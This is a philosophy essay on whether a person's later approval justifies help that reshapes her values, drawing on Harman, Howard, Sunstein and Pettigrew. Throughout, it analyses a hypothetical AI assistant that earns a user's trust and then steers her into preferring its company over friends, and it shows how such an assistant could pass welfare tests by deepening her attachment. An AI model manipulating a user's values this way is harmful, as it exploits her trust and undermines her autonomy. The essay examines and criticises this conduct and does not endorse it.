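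Quoyle's parents admire good-looking, assertive go-getters, and he is awkward and shy. Their disapproval hurts him so much that he tries to become what they admire, and in the process he adopts their view of what makes a man worth loving. He cannot meet that standard, and each failure hurts him and lowers his opinion of himself, until he is an easy target for someone like Petal Bear. Nobody has indoctrinated him, and a boy with a different temperament could have grown up in the same house with his self-esteem intact. Quoyle's own nature explains so much of his low opinion of himself that it is hard to call that opinion alien to him.

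A theorist might add a third condition, that a judgement counts only if the person has enough self-esteem. Hawkins doubts that this would be as widely accepted as the requirement that the person be informed, and it is unclear how much self-esteem is enough. In practice we decide that somebody has too little by judging her choices to be bad for her. If so, we can't set the level without first agreeing on what is good for people, which the theory was supposed to leave to each person's own judgement.

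Hawkins doubts that the horizon problem can be solved as long as what is good for a person ultimately depends on her present outlook, even if only because that outlook determines which conditions to apply. She does not claim to have proved this. She would keep the idea that a good life must be one the person could appreciate while living it, but drop the idea that a bad life must seem bad to the person living it. The hungry wife would appreciate being healthy and free of domination if she lived that way and had values to match, even though nothing we said could convince her of this now.

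A critic may suspect that this verdict rests on a belief that obedience is objectively bad. Hawkins answers that objectivists think a thing can be good for someone who could never appreciate it, and she rejects that view. The answer is fair, but her proposal does not protect Nora. Nora would appreciate the life that Comfort leads to, because Comfort gives her the values to match. Hawkins says we react to the wife as we do because the wife cannot appreciate how bad acute suffering is, but Nora need not be suffering at all.

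### Winning trust before changing values

Hawkins is writing about upbringing and character, not helpers, but we can infer from her example that a helper could defeat the test deliberately. Suppose Nora's assistant never lies to her. For months it spots an error in her lease, explains her test results and keeps her company on bad evenings, and she comes to trust it. It starts to praise solitude only after it has her trust, and it points out, truthfully, how much time friendships can take and how disappointing they can be.

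Nora probably would not have resisted if she had paid attention to this while it was happening. Unlike the daughter, who never had the values that would have made her object, Nora used to be wary of any product that recommended itself, but her wariness faded as her trust grew. Testing her trust separately would not help, because she formed it on good evidence and would have been happy to watch it form. Each change therefore passes the test, even though Nora might have refused the whole series if asked when she first switched the assistant on.

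Sumner could therefore test the whole series at once by asking whether Nora would have agreed to it at the start. She would have refused. But a man who despises opera would also refuse a plan to make him love it, and if he came to love it because a friend kept taking him along, we would normally still consider that love his own.

The later test does better in some versions of the story, because it excludes approval that would not survive Nora's learning how the helper obtained it. Suppose we tell her everything, including that the company earns more the longer she talks to its assistant. If she is appalled and wants her old values back, her approval of Comfort fails the test. But she may say, like the pianist, that she dislikes the method and loves the result.

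Whether that reaction counts depends on what might have distorted it. If the assistant had discouraged Nora from discussing it with anyone else, Christman could compare this to the daughter's school. If the assistant had merely won her trust, he could disqualify her reaction only by treating trust itself as a distortion. Hardly anything people learn from their parents, teachers and friends would then be their own.

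Christman also says that people should examine their traits piecemeal, because nobody can look at the whole of herself from outside. This is sensible, but it has the same weakness as Bruckner's appeal to reflection. When Nora examined any one attitude that the assistant had given her, she would rely on the others it had given her.

Other people may be able to help screen out manipulated approval. Shemmer suggests that when a fully informed version of a person advises her, someone she reasonably trusts must be able to see why she should accept the advice. We could apply this test to the assistant's advice, as long as the assistant doesn't count as the trusted person. Nora's sister could then ask why a lonely woman should stop looking for friends, but she would be applying her own view of what is good for Nora.

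*Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (Hyun, 1999) defines authentic values by their actual history, which must be free of coercion and manipulation. On this account, it does not matter that Nora or the daughter would not have resisted. But we would need to know which influences are manipulative, and it is far from obvious whether the assistant manipulated a woman if it told her only true things and she had good reason to trust it.

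The assistant might not even need to influence her values. Suppose Nora is rejection-sensitive, like Quoyle. She goes to a group once, nobody speaks to her, and she decides she is not the sort of person people want to know. When she asks the assistant, it honestly tells her that many newcomers have a bad first evening and later make friends. She believes it, but she still feels she is the exception, and she is relieved to have company that will never turn her away. If further facts would not change that feeling, her approval could meet both of Sumner's conditions, even though it depends on a low opinion of herself that the assistant did nothing to create.

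## Does it justify an act that the person will later be glad of it?

Parents often tell a child who hates practising the piano that she will be glad of the lessons one day. Nora's assistant could make a similar prediction before it starts to praise solitude, and it would be right, since Nora rates her life 9 out of 10 after Comfort. Even if her approval does not make Comfort good for her, it might still justify what the assistant did. Many people think that later endorsement, meaning a person's approval of an act after it has happened, can justify the act. But the act may have produced the standard by which the person endorses it.

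### A paper and a deaf baby

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work. By "glad" she means that she would prefer what she had done to the alternative, whether or not she felt happy about it.

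Harman imagines parents who apply this seemingly good reasoning to their deaf baby, Stevie. A cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve electrically, would let him understand speech. Without one, he will probably become a happy deaf adult whose friendships, interests and character have been greatly shaped by his deafness. His parents will love the man he has become and will not wish that he had turned out completely different, so they will be glad they refused the implant. Harman denies that this gives them good reason to refuse it.

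The parents' gladness would not be a mistake. Stevie's parents will know all the facts, and it is perfectly reasonable to love a son as he is. Harman contrasts them with someone on a drug that makes her happy with terrible choices, and with an explorer who believes, on misleading evidence, that a worthless expedition was a triumph.

Even if Stevie's parents' later preference will be reasonable, they need not adopt it now. This conflicts with a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if a person reasonably expects that she will reasonably prefer something in the future, and that she will then be at least as well placed to know the facts and judge what is valuable, she should prefer it already. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because they aim at the truth, which stays the same, so a better-informed future self is a kind of expert. But what it is reasonable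 to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes. Stevie's parents cannot yet love the character that 20 years of deafness would give him.

Harman also assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people dispute. Her other main example avoids this dispute. A 14-year-old is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited, even if she admits that waiting would have made her life go better and made her a better mother. That attitude will be reasonable, but she has no child to love yet, and she should wait.

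The reasoning about the paper is sound because the same fact, that things will go better if Harman works on it, explains both why she should and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is only evidence that working is the right choice. Harman notes that someone who thinks wellbeing consists in satisfied desires would disagree, and so would many judgement-based theorists, because on their views the later attitude can itself help make the choice good.

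Harman thinks that future gladness is typically good evidence that one should do something, but that certain facts defeat it. She gives a partial list:

- the gladness would be unreasonable;
- it would result from misleading evidence;
- it would come from love for somebody or attachment to them;
- it would come from the person's inability to identify with who she would otherwise have been.

A person reasons badly only if the defeating fact is obvious enough to her. If she has no idea that her evidence will mislead her, she reasons well but is unlucky.

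The last item on the list applies to changes that many people would welcome. Harman imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime. She would become tougher and more respectful of authority and come to value these traits, though she now does not mind her "laziness" and likes to challenge authority. She concludes that her future gladness is no reason to enlist. Comfort could change Nora similarly. After a few months, she might no longer identify with the woman who would have gone to choir practice every week, and she might have become attached to the assistant. An assistant that foresaw this could not treat her future gladness as evidence that it should persuade her.

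It would not help to point out that Nora would be more glad of Comfort than of Friends. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a career and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave them all considerably worse off, so Mary should not have one. If she did, she would love the child and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she does not, she will be only mildly pleased with her decision, because people rarely feel as strongly about having been prudent as they do about their children.

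Attachment can also distort what people tell others about their lives. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, imagines a mysterious box that gives everyone who opens it a new kind of experience. They are all glad they opened it, do not seem deluded, and appear to be living more fulfilling lives. She thinks you could rationally open the box on this evidence, even if you couldn't imagine what was inside. But when parents say they are glad they had children, they may be expressing love for those children rather than comparing their lives with the ones they would have had without them. Harman advises discussing with people what their judgements are based on, since not all such testimony is distorted. Someone considering Comfort should likewise want to know more about its users than that they are glad they have it.

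### Deciding for somebody else

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, considers what happens when "I'll be glad I did it" becomes "you'll be glad I did it". Harman asks whether the gladness shows what a person should do, all things considered, while Howard asks whether it shows that an act is a permissible way to treat a particular person. If John will be glad of a surprise party, he may have no complaint against the friends who throw it, but his husband, who was planning to cook him a special dinner, still might.

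Gerald Dworkin gives the best-known statement of the idea in *Paternalism*. Parents may restrict a child's freedom, and sometimes must, because children lack some of the abilities that rational decisions require. For instance, they find it hard to put off a reward for long. Dworkin describes such restrictions as the parent's wager that the child will later see they were wise. He calls this later approval future-oriented consent, which depends on "what the child will come to welcome" rather than what she welcomes now.

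Howard takes Dworkin to mean that a restriction is justified if the parent can reasonably expect the child to accept it one day. But Dworkin introduces future-oriented consent as a limit on parental power. It rules out restrictions that the child will never accept, which doesn't imply that parents may do anything to her that she will later accept.

Dworkin is also wary of extending the idea to adults. Some philosophers argue that adults are often as irrational as children, so that coercing them for their own good only carries out their "real will". Dworkin would rather admit that we are interfering with them. He still thinks consent is the only acceptable basis for deciding when this is justified, but for adults he looks to what they have agreed to, or rationally would agree to, in advance. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas, because he knew what the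 Sirens' song would do to him. Nora gave her assistant no such instruction, and she would have refused if it had asked her at the start.

A person can also be glad of a result without endorsing the decision that led to it. Howard imagines a father who gambles his child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be delighted with the money and still think the father should never have taken the risk. Howard therefore asks whether the person will later endorse the decision itself.

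### Two converts

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, agrees that we must be able to argue that a person will accept a paternalistic decision once she has developed or recovered her rational powers. But he denies that this is enough to justify the decision. He imagines two people of sound mind with different religious or philosophical beliefs, and a psychological process that would convert each to the other's view. Rawls says we may not impose this process on them against their wishes, even if both would in time conscientiously accept their new beliefs.

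Because the example involves a swap, each convert ends up endorsing the belief that the process removed from the other. Their acceptance therefore shows only that the process works, not that either belief was an improvement.

Howard retells the story with a psychiatrist who gives a patient shock therapy to change her philosophical beliefs. The psychiatrist can say this is permissible because she will be glad of it. But if his only explanation for her gladness is that he gave her the treatment, he has told us what caused her attitude without justifying the treatment.

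Howard nevertheless thinks Rawls moves too quickly. If the treatment simply implants acceptance, that acceptance justifies nothing. But the treatment might lead the patient to develop new values over time, and she might be able to defend both those values and the treatment with reasons that do not mention how she came by them. Everyone's values have causes, including their upbringing, relationships and bodies. Piano lessons may cause a woman to love music, but when she says she is glad of them because she can now play Schubert with her friends, she gives a good reason.

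This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that an act can never gain support from an attitude it caused. It is less effective against Rawls, who requires two things besides later acceptance. The person's reason and will must evidently have failed or be absent, and the intervention must follow principles of justice and what we know of her more permanent aims. If we know too little about those aims, Rawls says we should secure primary goods, which are things a person wants whatever else she wants. Howard sets aside the patient's lack of consent to treatment because parents constantly shape their children's values without asking. But Nora is an adult whose reason has not failed, so Rawls would not let a helper impose Comfort on her, however good her later reasons for liking it.

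### The clown's legs

Howard's most striking example is a supposedly true story told by A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family tried to explain on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and that nowadays some people would take a poor view of that.

The father could have predicted that his son would be grateful, perhaps because he was grateful to his own father. Howard thinks he was obviously not justified in breaking the boy's legs, but she does not want to rely on the claim that it is worse to walk like a clown, which the Fratellinis would deny. Instead she points out that the injury will greatly reduce what the boy can do with his life, as the father himself must admit. People with few options sometimes come to prefer whatever is left, like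 Elster's fox. So the father cannot tell in advance whether his son's gladness would be a real love of clowning or only a way of making do, which would not justify the injury. His son will also be glad if he leaves the legs alone, and only that gladness can be trusted in advance, so the father is justified in leaving them alone.

This explanation does not entirely avoid the question of which lives are better. A son whose legs are intact also loses an option, because he can never have the family walk. The father has to judge that broken legs take away more than they add, which requires some idea of which options matter. This is easy in his case, since breaking his son's legs would rule out hundreds of careers for the sake of one. It is harder for parents who make a gifted child practise the violin for six hours a day.

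The same difficulty affects what Howard says about Stevie. She argues that his mother need not regard his future gladness as making do, because his mother can reasonably think that deafness makes some goals harder to reach without putting them out of reach. When deafness does reduce someone's options, Howard thinks the way other people treat them is often to blame. This will not convince somebody who counts hearing music as an important option.

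### When every future endorses itself

Howard concludes that a helper must consider the attitudes a person would have in all the relevant possible futures and not just in the one the helper favours. On her rule, an act is justified if the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. If she would regret neither, as with the clown, the helper can still ask whether either endorsement might be mere making do. Her method gives these results:

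| Act | Attitude if it happens | Attitude if it does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper | Glad | Regret | Work |
| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps making do | Glad | Leave them alone |
| Sending Milo to school | Regret | Regret | Undecided |
| Giving Stevie an implant | Glad | Glad | Undecided |

Milo, the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, longs to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. Howard thinks we have to decide on other grounds in both his case and Stevie's. She allows that Stevie's mother could still choose wrongly. Some advocates for deaf children accept that Stevie would be glad of either choice but still argue that giving implants to infants harms the children and shows disrespect to the deaf community. Harman would agree that both choices are not made reasonable just because the person would be glad of either, since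 the 14-year-old will also be glad whether she has a baby now or waits.

In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden (2015) call a decision self-reinforcing if, whichever option you choose, you will come to think it was best. The choice between Friends and Comfort is self-reinforcing, because Nora would prefer whichever of the two lives she ended up with. If Comfort leaves her free to join the choir whenever she likes, Howard's argument about shrinking options gives us little reason to discount her gladness.

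But under Howard's method, we must also consider the future in which the assistant leaves Nora alone. She would then rate her life at 4. If she learned what the assistant might have done, she would be sorry to have missed Friends, which she would rate at 7, and relieved to have missed Comfort, which she would rate at 2. So on Howard's rule, Nora's attitudes justify choosing Friends over doing nothing, but not choosing Comfort over doing nothing. The rule doesn't make Comfort wrong, but the assistant would need some other justification for it.

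Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers a way to decide between self-reinforcing options, though he is writing about people who choose for themselves. He thinks a person's present values should count alongside her future ones. In his example, you are choosing between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. Whichever you read, you will become so absorbed in it that you will be glad you chose it, and you would be equally glad either way. You now much prefer the romance, and this preference breaks the tie.

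Pettigrew's rule takes a weighted average of how a person would rate an option at different times. Suppose Nora's future rating has a weight of *w* and her present rating has a weight of 1 − *w*. Friends scores 7 at both times, so its average is 7 whatever the weights are. Comfort scores 2 now and 9 later, so its average is 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 2 + 7*w*. With equal weights this is 5.5, and it exceeds 7 only if *w* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Pettigrew also thinks we should give a future self less weight the further her values are from our present ones, so it would be hard to justify giving that much weight to the Nora whom Comfort would create.

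This lets Nora's original standard influence the result without deciding it. It doesn't help in Stevie's case, because a baby has no view about whether he would rather be deaf or hearing, and his parents' present values are not his. Someone has to judge which life is better or find another reason for choosing.

### How much does gladness prove?

Harman and Howard agree that gladness can be reasonable without justifying the act that led to it. Harman thinks the prediction that you will be glad is a good reason to think you should act, unless something defeats it. But Howard thinks it is no reason at all on its own, and that the helper must show what else supports the act.

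They also disagree about attitudes that result from a change in who someone is. Harman's list of defeaters excludes these attitudes as evidence. Howard objects that this would exclude much of what parents do, since piano lessons, camping trips and throwing away a tattered security blanket can all help to form a child's character. Parents could justify bedtimes by predicting that the child will be glad of them, but not much else. Harman could reply that parents should ask directly whether learning the piano is worthwhile. But Howard thinks that parents can sometimes predict what a child will endorse even when they can't tell what would be best for the child. For example, about nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, who cannot easily imagine a deaf life but can ask deaf adults about theirs.

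Howard's rule about gladness and regret is another possible point of disagreement. Howard takes Harman to have rejected a very similar principle, but Harman leaves it open. Harman worries that if love can make it reasonable to be glad of a worse outcome, some kind of aversion might make it reasonable to regret a better one. A person could then be glad to have done the wrong thing when she would have regretted doing the right one. Harman considers torture as a possible source of such aversions, but doubts that anyone who had accepted torture to save her own child could reasonably regret it, and finds no clear example.

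On the first disagreement, Howard seems right about helpers, even if Harman is right about papers. A helper can choose an act because it will make the person glad, and that gladness is then poor evidence that the act was worthwhile.

A helper could satisfy Howard's rule in the same way, by producing the regret as well. Suppose the company that makes Nora's assistant first runs a long advertising campaign that leaves her wanting an artificial companion more than she wants friends. She would then be glad to get Comfort and would regret going without it. If we start the comparison after the campaign, her attitudes justify selling it to her. So the relevant futures have to include one in which she never saw the advertisements and might be glad to have missed them and the assistant.

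## Whose verdict counts when help changes the standard it is judged by?

A government that steers people's choices for their own good also has to decide which of their attitudes to consult. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that predictably change what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. For example, a cafeteria manager can put the salads at the front, or an employer can enrol all its staff in a pension scheme and let them opt out. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, points out that this definition is broad enough to cover slipping Valium into a rich and stingy uncle's dinner before asking him for a loan. The definition also covers Comfort, since the choir still meets and Nora could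 still go.

Thaler and Sunstein therefore need a way to tell good nudges from bad ones. They propose that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, interprets the test as hypothetical. A nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needs, and no temptations or errors of reasoning to mislead her. Nobody has to actually ask her. Pettigrew adds that she must be glad that somebody nudged her, not only glad of what she chose, since some people would rather make their own mistakes. Howard similarly requires that a person endorse the decision as well as the result.

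The test can be read as a version of approval-based benefit or as something weaker. Hausman asks whether people must actually be better off and also think so, or whether thinking so is enough. Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) answers that the aim is welfare, and that people's own judgements are good but imperfect evidence of whether a nudge has increased it.

Sunstein was replying to the economist Robert Sugden, who had complained that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their test. On one reading, a nudge is justified if the person admits that she lacks self-control and wants help with it. This respects her judgement, but Sugden thinks it applies to only a few cases. On the other, a nudge is justified if it gives her what she would choose if she were fully informed and made no mistakes. That would justify many more nudges, but Sugden calls it straightforwardly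 paternalistic, and he doubts that people have such hidden preferences at all. Behavioural economists have found that people often form a preference only when they have to choose, and that it depends on how the options are presented. If a person had no preference beforehand, an official who claims to have uncovered one has made it up.

Sunstein responds by sorting nudges into three categories. Some help people do what they already want to do. Luke, for example, sometimes forgets his heart medicine and is glad of his doctor's text reminders. Friends belongs here, because the assistant helps Nora find the friends she already wants. Other nudges help people with their self-control, as when Ted finally gives up smoking because he can't bear the pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. Sugden accepts that the test works in both categories, but he disagrees with Sunstein about how many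 people want help with self-control. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of this kind, and 70 per cent said yes. Sugden replies that the question was itself a nudge, because it began by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue. He would rather see how many people use devices that restrain them. When a British betting firm with 2.7 million online customers let them lock themselves out of their accounts, they locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900.

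Comfort belongs to the remaining category, in which the nudge forms or changes the preference by which the person later judges it.

### When the nudge forms the preference

One of Sunstein's examples is Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have a risky operation. His doctor advises him to have it and emphasises how much he could lose by refusing. Thomas agrees and is content with his decision. If the doctor had instead advised against the operation and emphasised how much he could lose by having it, Thomas would have been just as content to refuse. Both pieces of advice pass the test, so the doctor can't use it to choose between them.

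Sunstein admits this, saying that there is no way to choose between the two worlds without "at least some kind of welfarist analysis", a direct inquiry into what would be good for Thomas. He also admits that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge can pass the test by altering people's preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. But he thinks the test still rules out some nudges. If a redesigned cafeteria leads a woman to choose salad and she dislikes it, the redesign fails.

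This is less of a safeguard than it sounds. If nudges fail only when people end up disliking them, the test excludes only clumsy influence. An assistant that clumsily tried to talk Nora out of wanting friends would fail, while Comfort would pass.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem in transformative experiences. They trace the test's appeal to the liberal political tradition, which gives people authority over their own lives. But when a choice will change someone's life, she might be happy with it either way, and a lawmaker then gets no unique answer from her judgement. They think criteria of welfare may settle such cases, but acknowledge serious questions about incommensurability, the possibility that two lives can't be compared on a common scale.

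Someone who accepts a judgement-based theory cannot use this solution, because on her view no separate fact about welfare can settle conflicts between a person's judgements. She would have to say which judgements count, which is what she hoped to learn from the test.

Others could fall back on what is good for most people. Hausman would rely on prudential rules of thumb, such as saving for old age, which hold for most people but not everyone. Sunstein suggests finding out what informed people usually pick when they choose actively. Either method would probably favour Friends, but both would mislead a helper about Ira, the contented man who takes no pleasure in company. Sunstein's method also requires people whose choices no assistant has influenced, and they may become harder to find.

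Sugden also objects to Sunstein's assumption that Thomas's judgement will stay the same once the doctor has influenced it. If Thomas's preference depends on how somebody describes the operation, he might look at a medical website shortly before surgery, see the risks described differently, and wish he had refused. His judgement varies with the context, so it can't determine the context in which he ought to judge. Nora's rating could be unstable in the same way. She might give a 9 while chatting with the assistant at home and only a 5 after a weekend with her sister. We would then have to decide which was her later verdict before we could ask whether Comfort had passed.

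Fabian and Dold (2022) object in *Agentic preferences* that approval after the event can license manipulation. They discuss a proposal to reduce food waste by giving diners smaller plates, supposedly to correct an illusion that makes them take too much. The diners are just as satisfied as before. But people also use plate size to judge how much it is normal to eat, so the smaller plates may have introduced a bias instead of removing one, and we cannot tell which from the diners' satisfaction.

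Fabian and Dold would rely instead on what they call agentic preferences. A person develops these by trying things, noticing how she feels and adjusting her aims, until her preferences are fairly stable and her own. Someone who wants to be an astronaut may keep skipping the gym but love her astrochemistry course, and conclude that research would suit her better. If Nora has had close friends before and missed them when she moved, her wish for friends is probably agentic. A preference for the assistant's company would be less likely to count as agentic if she had acquired it without ever going back to the choir. But if Nora talks to the assistant after every evening out, it can influence how she interprets a dull one.

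### Two would-be parents

Asking people afterwards is not enough, and Pettigrew uses two examples to show why asking them beforehand as well does not solve the problem either. In both, a childless man is deciding whether to adopt, and the figures represent how much he values each life. If he does not adopt, his values will stay as they are.

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before adopting | 12 | 8 |
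| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Happy Parent enjoys his friends and his volunteering, and slightly prefers to remain childless. If he adopted, he would love the child so much that he would be very glad he had. If a government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad of it afterwards, so the nudge would pass Thaler and Sunstein's test. Pettigrew thinks it should not pass, because the government would have steered him towards something he did not want, knowing that he would come to want it.

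If we also asked him beforehand, he would refuse. But Unhappy Parent would agree at both times. He prefers parenthood to childlessness now, by 128 to 120, and would still prefer it after adopting, by 12 to 8. However, adopting would make him value both lives much less. He would give up a life he values at 120 for one he would value at 12, though he would never say that he had chosen wrongly. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay childless and put up with a slight regret.

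The man's answers don't show this because he makes each comparison at a single time. After adopting, he compares life as a parent with childless life as he then sees it, which he rates at 8. But if he had stayed childless, he would never have seen it that way.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, reviews several ways of deciding between a person's earlier and later values. One is to deny that her values have really changed. Someone may prefer rollercoasters at 20 and steam trains at 90 because she has always preferred whatever gives her the most physical pleasure. The company that made Nora's assistant could likewise say that she had only ever wanted not to feel lonely, and that Comfort was another way to achieve this. But by her original standard, the life Comfort leads to scores 2, lower than the lonely life she already has, so she must have wanted more than relief from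 loneliness. Another way is to ask which values she would prefer to have, but Pettigrew points out that this preference may change along with the others.

His own solution is the weighted average of present and later ratings, which he defends by treating a person as a group of selves, one for each time in her life. Only the selves who would exist in a given life get to judge it, so the figures of 4 and 8 that the two parents give to childless life drop out. Suppose the man gives his present self a weight of 3/4 and his future self 1/4. Pettigrew's calculations are as follows:

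- For Happy Parent, adopting is worth (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38, and staying childless is worth 12.
- For Unhappy Parent, adopting is worth (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99, and staying childless is worth 120.

On Pettigrew's revised test, a nudge is legitimate if these averages favour it both before and after it happens. Both checks are needed because people may give the most weight to whichever self is present. If each man gives 3/4 of the weight to his new self after adopting, Happy Parent's averages become 98 for adopting and 12 for not adopting, while Unhappy Parent's become 41 and 120. So the government may nudge Happy Parent into adopting, but not Unhappy Parent.

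This result is awkward because Pettigrew began by rejecting the original test for permitting the nudge in Happy Parent's case, and his own test permits it too. With these figures, Happy Parent's future self needs a weight of only just over 1/30 for the average to favour adoption. Pettigrew can say that a man who gives his future self any significant weight already has a good reason to adopt, so the government would only be helping him act on it. That is plausible as advice to the man, but less so as permission for somebody else to steer him, since he could have worked out the average himself and still said no.

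### No ranking that everyone accepts

Pettigrew's test also requires a person to accept that a life she does not prefer may be better for her. Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, explains why such conflicts are hard to avoid. In his example, you will prefer being unmarried if you get married, and you will prefer being married if you stay unmarried. He argues that we risk contradicting ourselves if we hold both that a person's good depends on her desires and that she has to prefer whichever option is better for her.

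Suppose that marriage is better for you whatever you do. Then if you marry, you will prefer being unmarried, which is the worse life. The same problem arises if staying unmarried is better and you stay unmarried. We could let the ranking depend on what you do, so that the life you don't choose is always the better one, but that ranking would not help you choose.

Nora's preferences create the same difficulty in reverse, because she would be content either way. If she had Friends, she would prefer it to Comfort by 7 to 2, and if she had Comfort, she would prefer it to Friends by 9 to 5. Any fixed ranking of the two lives contradicts one of these preferences. A judgement-based theorist who wants a fixed ranking therefore has to say that Nora would be wrong about her own good in one of the lives, even if she would be well informed and not confused in both. The theorist could instead say that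 each life is better for Nora if she leads it, but then a helper could not use the theory to decide which life to bring about.

Pettigrew avoids the inconsistency by denying that the life a person prefers at a given time is always the better one for her. Unhappy Parent can still slightly wish he had adopted, even though not adopting was better for him. That seems acceptable in exchange for a stable answer, but the answer is stable only if the weights are. If Nora gives more weight to whichever self is present, Comfort can look bad for her before it happens and good for her afterwards.

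### How Comfort fares

This table applies the tests to Nora's scores out of 10. For the weighted averages, I assume her values stay the same both with no assistant and after Friends.

| What counts | No assistant | Friends | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her later rating of the life she gets | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Her present rating | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Present 3/4, later 1/4 | 4 | 7 | 3.75 |
| Present 1/2, later 1/2 | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
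| Present 1/4, later 3/4 | 4 | 7 | 7.25 |

If we ask Nora only afterwards, Friends and Comfort both pass, and Comfort gets the higher rating. If we ask her both before and after, only Friends passes, because beforehand she prefers even her lonely life to Comfort.

The weighted test's verdict on Comfort depends on how much weight Nora's present self is given. If the weight is 3/4, Comfort scores (3/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 9) = 3.75, slightly less than the 4 for having no assistant. If the weights are equal, it scores 5.5 and passes easily. It passes only if her present self has a weight of less than 5/7, about 71 per cent. Few people could say whether 70 or 72 per cent described them better, but the test allows the assistant to persuade Nora to do without friends at the first figure and not at the second.

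Comfort would do better than Friends only if that weight were below 2/7. But Pettigrew compares a nudge with what the person would otherwise have done, and without the assistant Nora would have stayed at home. A company could therefore sell an assistant that offered only Comfort, and it would pass the test with equal weights even though Friends would have been much better for her. Whoever applies the test should compare Comfort with the best help the assistant could have given.

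Pettigrew allows a person to divide the weight equally among all her selves. Suppose Nora has had her original standard for 20 years and would have the new one for another 60. If each year counts equally, her original standard gets a weight of 1/4 and Comfort scores 7.25, which beats Friends. If she had held the original standard for 40 years and would have the new one for only 40 more, Comfort would score 5.5 and lose to Friends. Oddly, a helper could therefore justify replacing a young woman's values more easily than an older woman's, because the young woman would live with the new ones for longer.

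We might give long-held values extra weight, but it is hard to say how much. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, discusses the related objection that desire theories give the wrong value to fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in a desire's strength.

### Making her like it enough

Changes in strength are a serious problem for the weighted test. If Nora's present self has a weight of 3/4, Comfort does better than no assistant only if her later score for it is above 10, which is impossible because her scale stops at 10. To do better than Friends, Comfort would need a later score above 22. But Pettigrew's figures represent how much a person values a life, and he sets no upper limit on them. Happy Parent values parenthood at 8 before he adopts and at 128 afterwards, and adoption has the higher average only because he comes to love the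 child so much.

If Nora could become attached enough to her assistant, Comfort would pass as well. Halving her later self's weight would nearly double the score Comfort needs, but a high enough score would always pass. With a weight of 1/100, a later score above 502 would beat Friends. Perhaps no assistant could create an attachment that strong, but the test still gives a helper a reason to try. The helper has to make Nora want something more intensely later if she wants it less now.

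We could prevent this by capping the scores. In his book, Pettigrew considers several proposals for comparing the values of different selves, including the zero-one rule, which rescales each self's figures so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. By Nora's original standard, Comfort would then get 0, no assistant 0.4 and Friends 1. By her later standard, Comfort would get 1, however much she came to love it. Comfort could never beat Friends, and would tie with it only if her present self had no weight. It would still beat no assistant if her later self had a weight of more than 0.4.

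But the zero-one rule gives the wrong answer about Unhappy Parent. He prefers parenthood to childlessness both before and after adopting, so parenthood gets 1 and childlessness gets 0 each time. The rule discards the fact that his life would go from 120 to 12. We need to consider how strongly people feel to see that a change has made them miserable, but doing so lets a helper get a favourable verdict by making them feel strongly.

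### What Pettigrew could reply

Pettigrew has several ways to resist this use of his test. He thinks a person should normally give each of her selves some weight, but none to a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. A vegetarian who is appalled that he once valued eating meat may ignore his past self's views. This reply does not help Nora much, because she is unlikely to find it morally abhorrent that a woman could stop wanting friends, though she may find it sad.

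Pettigrew also lets people give less weight to selves who seem alien to them. Nora may not recognise herself in a woman who would rather talk to an assistant than to anyone else. Pettigrew would allow her to discount this woman's values, but he doesn't require it, and he still expects her to give them some weight. The assistant might also persuade her that she would hardly change, and she would then give her later self too much weight.

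A better reply is that a helper has to know the person's weights, or at least what they would be if she set them. Pettigrew thinks a helper could learn something about them from what she says and from her past choices, but that such knowledge is hard to get. If she has never considered the matter, he requires strong evidence that, both before and after the nudge, she would set her weights in a way that favoured it. A government seldom has such evidence about individual citizens. An assistant that has talked to Nora every day for a year may have a lot of it. But the assistant can also ask her whether she would like help to stop wanting friends, so it has little excuse for guessing her weights instead.

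Pettigrew's most promising reply depends on how much power the influencer has over the person. He considers a government that nudges somebody into parenthood when she has not decided how much her future values should count and would not have decided in favour. On some accounts of autonomy, this is acceptable if she later endorses her new aims and how she acquired them. Pettigrew thinks it is still wrong, because governments should not shape their citizens' aims, just as they should not put party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same may be true of any actor with great power over a person's life. A plausible example is a company whose assistant advises millions of people who tell it more about their worries than they tell their friends.

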